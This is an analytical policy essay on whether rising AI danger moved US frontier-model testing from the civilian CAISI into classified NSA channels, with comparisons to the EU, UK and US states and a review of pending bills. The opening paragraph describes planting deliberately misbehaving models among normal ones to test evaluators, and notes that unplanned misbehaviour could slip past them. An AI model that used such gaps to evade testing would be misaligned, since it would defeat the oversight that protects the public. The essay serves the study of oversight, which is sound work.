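An inspector general or an outside assessor with clearances could run a blind trial of the NSA's testers. A developer would train a few models to misbehave in known ways and submit them among normal ones, and the assessor would count how many the testers caught. The assessor could publish that number without describing the models or the tests. A low number would reveal a serious gap, but the testers could do well and still miss a model whose misbehaviour nobody had planned.

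## Is rising danger what moves oversight into secret channels?

If secret testing leaves gaps, as it may with loss of control, then it matters how much more testing will become secret. A common-sense forecast is that secrecy will grow because each new model can do more harm than the last. Nobody has to want secrecy for its own sake, because the danger produces it in four steps:

1. A model crosses a threshold, for example by becoming able to break into company networks without expert help.
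2. Findings about the model become sensitive, because they would tell attackers what it can do or which systems are weak.
3. Officials give authority over testing to the agencies that already handle secrets.
4. Civilian testers lose access to the findings, and their best people leave for places where they can still do the work.

The process could also reinforce itself. The civilian body would have fewer experts when the next dangerous model arrives, so officials would have another reason to send the model to the NSA.

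If the forecast is right that rising danger moves oversight into secret channels, secrecy should increase soon after a jump in capability, mostly in the field where the jump happened. Other governments that face the same models should react similarly. A new president should find it hard to reverse the change while models are still improving.

### How well the steps match 2026

The first step of this explanation fits the events well. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI writes that Trump's officials had spent months dismissing worries about AI and national security, and describes a "remarkable shift" in what they said and did after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Trump signed EO 14409 two months after the announcement, and the order's benchmark covers hacking, the skill that had made Mythos alarming.

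In June, officials also put pressure on OpenAI, a company they weren't fighting, by asking it to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Fear of what the new models could do explains both this request and the similar export-control directive on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that month, whereas a grudge against Anthropic could explain only the directive.

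The second step, from danger to secrecy, is less reliable. UK AISI published hacking results for Mythos Preview in April, and CAISI helped it publish results for Kimi K3 in July. Both models were good enough at hacking to worry defenders, but the testers described their abilities without revealing attack methods. By contrast, Biden assigned tests of models' nuclear weapons knowledge to a classified channel in 2024 because the correct answers were already secret, and he would have had to do so even if the models were weak.

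CAISI lost its public voice more clearly than it lost access. Its staff kept testing frontier models, and Transformer reported in July that they were still among the strongest technical experts in Washington. They included Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. CAISI had apparently tested Anthropic's new technology days before the government took it offline. AI companies also reportedly briefed CAISI and the NSA on their encryption findings that summer. But neither the government nor the companies had to act on CAISI's advice, and its tests seem to have had little effect on the decision to take Anthropic's technology offline.

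Some of CAISI's decline also began too early for Mythos to have caused it. Its last report on an American model came out in December 2024, and Lutnick removed "Safety" from the centre's name in June 2025. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that in early 2026 Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, told a House panel that CAISI should concentrate on standards. Officials were therefore already steering the centre away from risk when the most alarming models arrived.

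### A small institute with no permanent director

Perhaps the work went to the NSA simply because CAISI was too weak to do it. CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of UK AISI's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Transformer reports a smaller gap, of almost six to one, because it puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million by including half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI's budget is between $80 million and $90 million. Transformer adds that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff.

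CAISI's leadership was equally thin. The White House had Collin Burns removed as director after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports a department official's statement that everyone had understood the appointment of Burns's successor, Chris Fall, to be temporary. That makes Fall's departure after three months look less like a crisis, but it also means that CAISI had only a caretaker in charge while other officials designed the new testing system. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

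An official who needed a serious hacking benchmark within 60 days could reasonably have preferred the NSA to a centre as weak as CAISI. But CAISI's weakness doesn't explain why it stopped publishing. It had written its earlier reports on a similarly small budget, and putting a finished report on a website costs almost nothing. The government was also partly responsible for that weakness, since the White House removed Burns and Congress set the budget.

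### Politics, China and the developers

The politics of the Trump administration explain the halt better. Transformer attributes the decision to block Mythos and Fable to a "war of influence" among people close to the President, including Sacks, Bessent and Wiles. People in such a contest have reason to dislike an independent report that might help the other side. Politics would also explain why the White House refused to release a framework it had called unclassified.

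Trump's politics can't explain all the secrecy, because classified testing was Biden's policy too. The bill that would give the NSA the most power comes from a Democrat, Gottheimer, and a Republican. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk. The NSA's role could therefore survive a change of president even if the restrictions on CAISI don't.

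Rivalry with China gives officials a reason to hide the weaknesses of American models and advertise those of Chinese ones, which is roughly the pattern of CAISI's publications since 2025. Members of Congress also think in terms of this rivalry. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, spoke of the Chinese Communist Party's heavy investment in AI when he presented a bill to put CAISI into law (Babin, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*). But China was already the main competitor in 2024, when the institute published reports on Claude and o1, so something else must have changed. Chinese models are also easier to write about, because CAISI doesn't depend on their developers' cooperation.

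American developers have an interest in keeping quiet about their models' faults, which probably helps explain the long gap in reports on American models before June 2026. That interest doesn't explain the NSA's new role. OpenAI had lobbied for a stronger CAISI, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to the June order by proposing mandatory third-party testing, as Lau, Frame and Lennett report. Classification also has a drawback for developers, who may be unable to advertise a good result from a secret test.

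### Other governments, same models

If danger alone is enough to move oversight into secret channels, it should do so in more than one country. The models sold in the EU, the UK and California are mostly the same ones that worry US federal officials.

| Place | Who oversees frontier models | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Some documents from developers; most of what they send the Commission is confidential |
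| California | State officials, including the emergency services office | Developers' safety plans and a report on each new model; anonymised yearly summaries of incidents from 2027 |
| New York | State officials, under a law that takes effect in January 2027 | Developers' safety plans |
| Illinois | State officials and independent auditors | Information from developers, who must have a yearly outside audit |
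| Britain | UK AISI, which has no regulatory powers | Detailed hacking results for named models; much less on chemical and biological tests |

The EU has given a civilian regulator, the European Commission, more power than any American agency has under EO 14409. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must assess serious risks, including loss of control, and report serious incidents.

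The EU's AI Act is weaker evidence against the forecast than it looks. European legislators passed it in 2024, before any model could do what Mythos did. National security remains the job of the member states, so the EU had no equivalent of the NSA to put in charge. The Commission must also protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The Act shows that a government can oversee frontier models without classifying the whole process, but the Commission's powers are too new for us to know how much it will tell the public about a dangerous model.

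Illinois is a closer comparison in time. Its legislature passed SB 315 shortly before Trump's order, judging from the sequence in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The law was the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI: The Washington Report*. So Illinois turned to auditors around the same time the federal government turned to the NSA and secrecy. Illinois could hardly have done otherwise, since states can't classify information and have no spy agencies. Lawmakers tend to use the institutions they have, and this alone could explain the difference.

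Britain is the best test of whether rising danger moves oversight into secret channels, because it could have made the same choice as Washington. It has a classification system and a signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ, with close ties to its AI testers, and it has tested the same American models. UK AISI nevertheless kept publishing hacking results as those models improved, so danger didn't have the same effect in Britain in the field where Washington became most secretive. UK AISI was more reserved about biology and chemistry, and danger may be limiting what it says in those fields.

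Britain's example alone can't settle whether rising danger moves oversight into secret channels. Britain has no frontier developer as large as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the United States may have more to lose if a report helps somebody attack or steal a model. But that difference concerns American interests and rivals, whereas the forecast was supposed to depend only on how dangerous the models are.

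### Evaluators inside the companies

Private oversight grew alongside the classified channel. In September 2026 Amodei called on every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic would offer them desks, access badges and company laptops, and Sam Altman quickly promised OpenAI would do the same, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

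Because they work inside the company, such evaluators could see things that a government tester with 30 days and an unreleased model would miss, such as how the company reacts to a worrying result and whether it shortens a test to meet a launch date. That might be particularly useful for detecting loss of control, which can first appear in a training run or in a company's internal use of a model. But the evaluators would still need the company's permission to be there.

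On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", but by November the administration hadn't explained how it would check that the companies were keeping their promises. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, asked what role was left for government testing if the companies set up their own evaluation systems or hired outsiders.

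These arrangements don't fit the forecast well. The companies offered outsiders more access just as they were warning that their models had become more dangerous, and nothing in the published plans requires those outsiders to have clearances. However, private oversight can also be secret. An evaluator bound by a nondisclosure agreement may tell a hospital as little as an NSA analyst would. Counting only classified tests would therefore underestimate how much oversight is secret.

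### The bills in Congress

Congress could make CAISI harder to push aside by giving it a law of its own, which it has so far lacked. The Science Committee approved the main House bill, Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, by 29 votes to none in June (House Science Committee's *Opening Statement*). Under the 16 June draft, which the committee later amended, the centre would conduct both classified and unclassified evaluations. Its director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send findings straight to the National Security Council (House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026)). Both rights would have been useful in June, when others decided what to do about Mythos.

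The draft would do less to ensure that evaluations are published. It lets the director publish them but doesn't require it, and the Commerce Department appoints the director, so a future White House could stop the reports again without breaking the law. Information that a developer gives the centre would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the centre could release it only with the developer's consent. No government could use it to regulate the developer's activities. These protections might persuade nervous companies to submit their models, which matters while testing is voluntary. They would also let a developer argue that an embarrassing result is based on its private information and must stay secret.

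Funding is also unsettled. The bill authorises $20 million a year, about a quarter of UK AISI's budget. Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, which would exceed the British budget, but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's sources blamed a House rule that capped the amount at $20 million. The authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

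The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would go further. The biggest developers would have to hire a private auditor licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce and give it unredacted records. Large developers would also have to publish their safety plans and a redacted report of a yearly compliance audit, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). This is close to the middle position on oversight, except that private auditors would do much of the checking.

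The bill would also replace improvised bans with a procedure. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with the threshold set at 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy. The developer could demand a quick hearing and go to court. Federal officials could not restrict a frontier model on those grounds in any other way, though they might still claim that an export-control order rested on different grounds.

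The July version of the bill would have overridden much of the frontier-safety law in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November, Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by 1 December, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

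The Gottheimer-Lawler bill, by contrast, moves towards compulsory review by the NSA. Congress could combine the two approaches, with the NSA judging hacking and weapons risks and licensed auditors judging the rest. It would then have to decide whose view prevails when they disagree about a model.

### After the elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. From January 2027 they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House (Akin's *A Political Shakeup* (2026)). Even if every Democrat votes for an AI bill, it will need four Republican senators to reach a final vote and eleven to survive a veto. Trump has said he will become "Mr. Veto", though he also expects to make deals, according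 to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026).

Hearings and subpoenas don't need his signature, so they will probably come first. Senator Hassan, who asked for the GAO's covert test and is expected to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, plans an early hearing on AI safety. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Public hearings could reveal why CAISI stopped publishing and who told it to, but they can't disclose what the NSA found in a classified test.

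Because Congress also has to fund the government, it could attach a larger budget for CAISI, or a duty to publish, to a spending bill that Trump would be reluctant to veto. The likely new committee chairs seem open to a bigger civilian role. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, wants NIST to write enforceable standards and wants independent audits before release. Mark Warner may take over the Intelligence Committee, which oversees the NSA, yet he has proposed that NIST lead the testing of AI models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

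### Telling the explanations apart

Rising danger best explains why an administration that had resisted AI oversight created a procedure for it in 2026, and why that procedure concentrates on hacking. It also explains much of the early secrecy over the encryption findings. CAISI's weakness helps explain why the NSA got the leading role. The halt in publication and the hidden framework look mainly political, while rivalry with China and the developers' wish for privacy help explain which models the public still hears about. The forecast is right about part of the change, but people who expect all oversight to become secret as models improve are treating several political choices as unavoidable.

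Future events could show whether this division is correct:

| What to watch for | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| CAISI again publishes reports on the strongest American models while they keep improving | Politics caused the halt, because the danger would still be rising |
| A new president in 2029 keeps the halt in place | Danger, or the security agencies' own interests, matters more than Trump's politics |
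| UK AISI stops publishing hacking results for new models | Danger leads to secrecy even where a civilian body is strong |
| Officials add biology to the classified benchmark soon after a model becomes dangerous in that field | Secrecy follows capability, as the forecast predicts |
| CAISI gets a much larger budget and takes over the lead in testing | Its weakness was the main reason for the NSA's role |
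| CAISI reports on weak Chinese models but not on equally weak American ones | Competition or developers' wishes decide what it publishes |
| A developer agrees to publication and officials still refuse | The secrecy is the government's choice |

The first evidence could come as early as 2027, when the new Congress can press officials to publish their reports while developers keep releasing stronger models. A refusal would be harder to interpret than publication, because officials would probably cite the danger whatever their real reason. Outsiders would have to judge that claim by whether officials also withheld reports on models that posed little danger.
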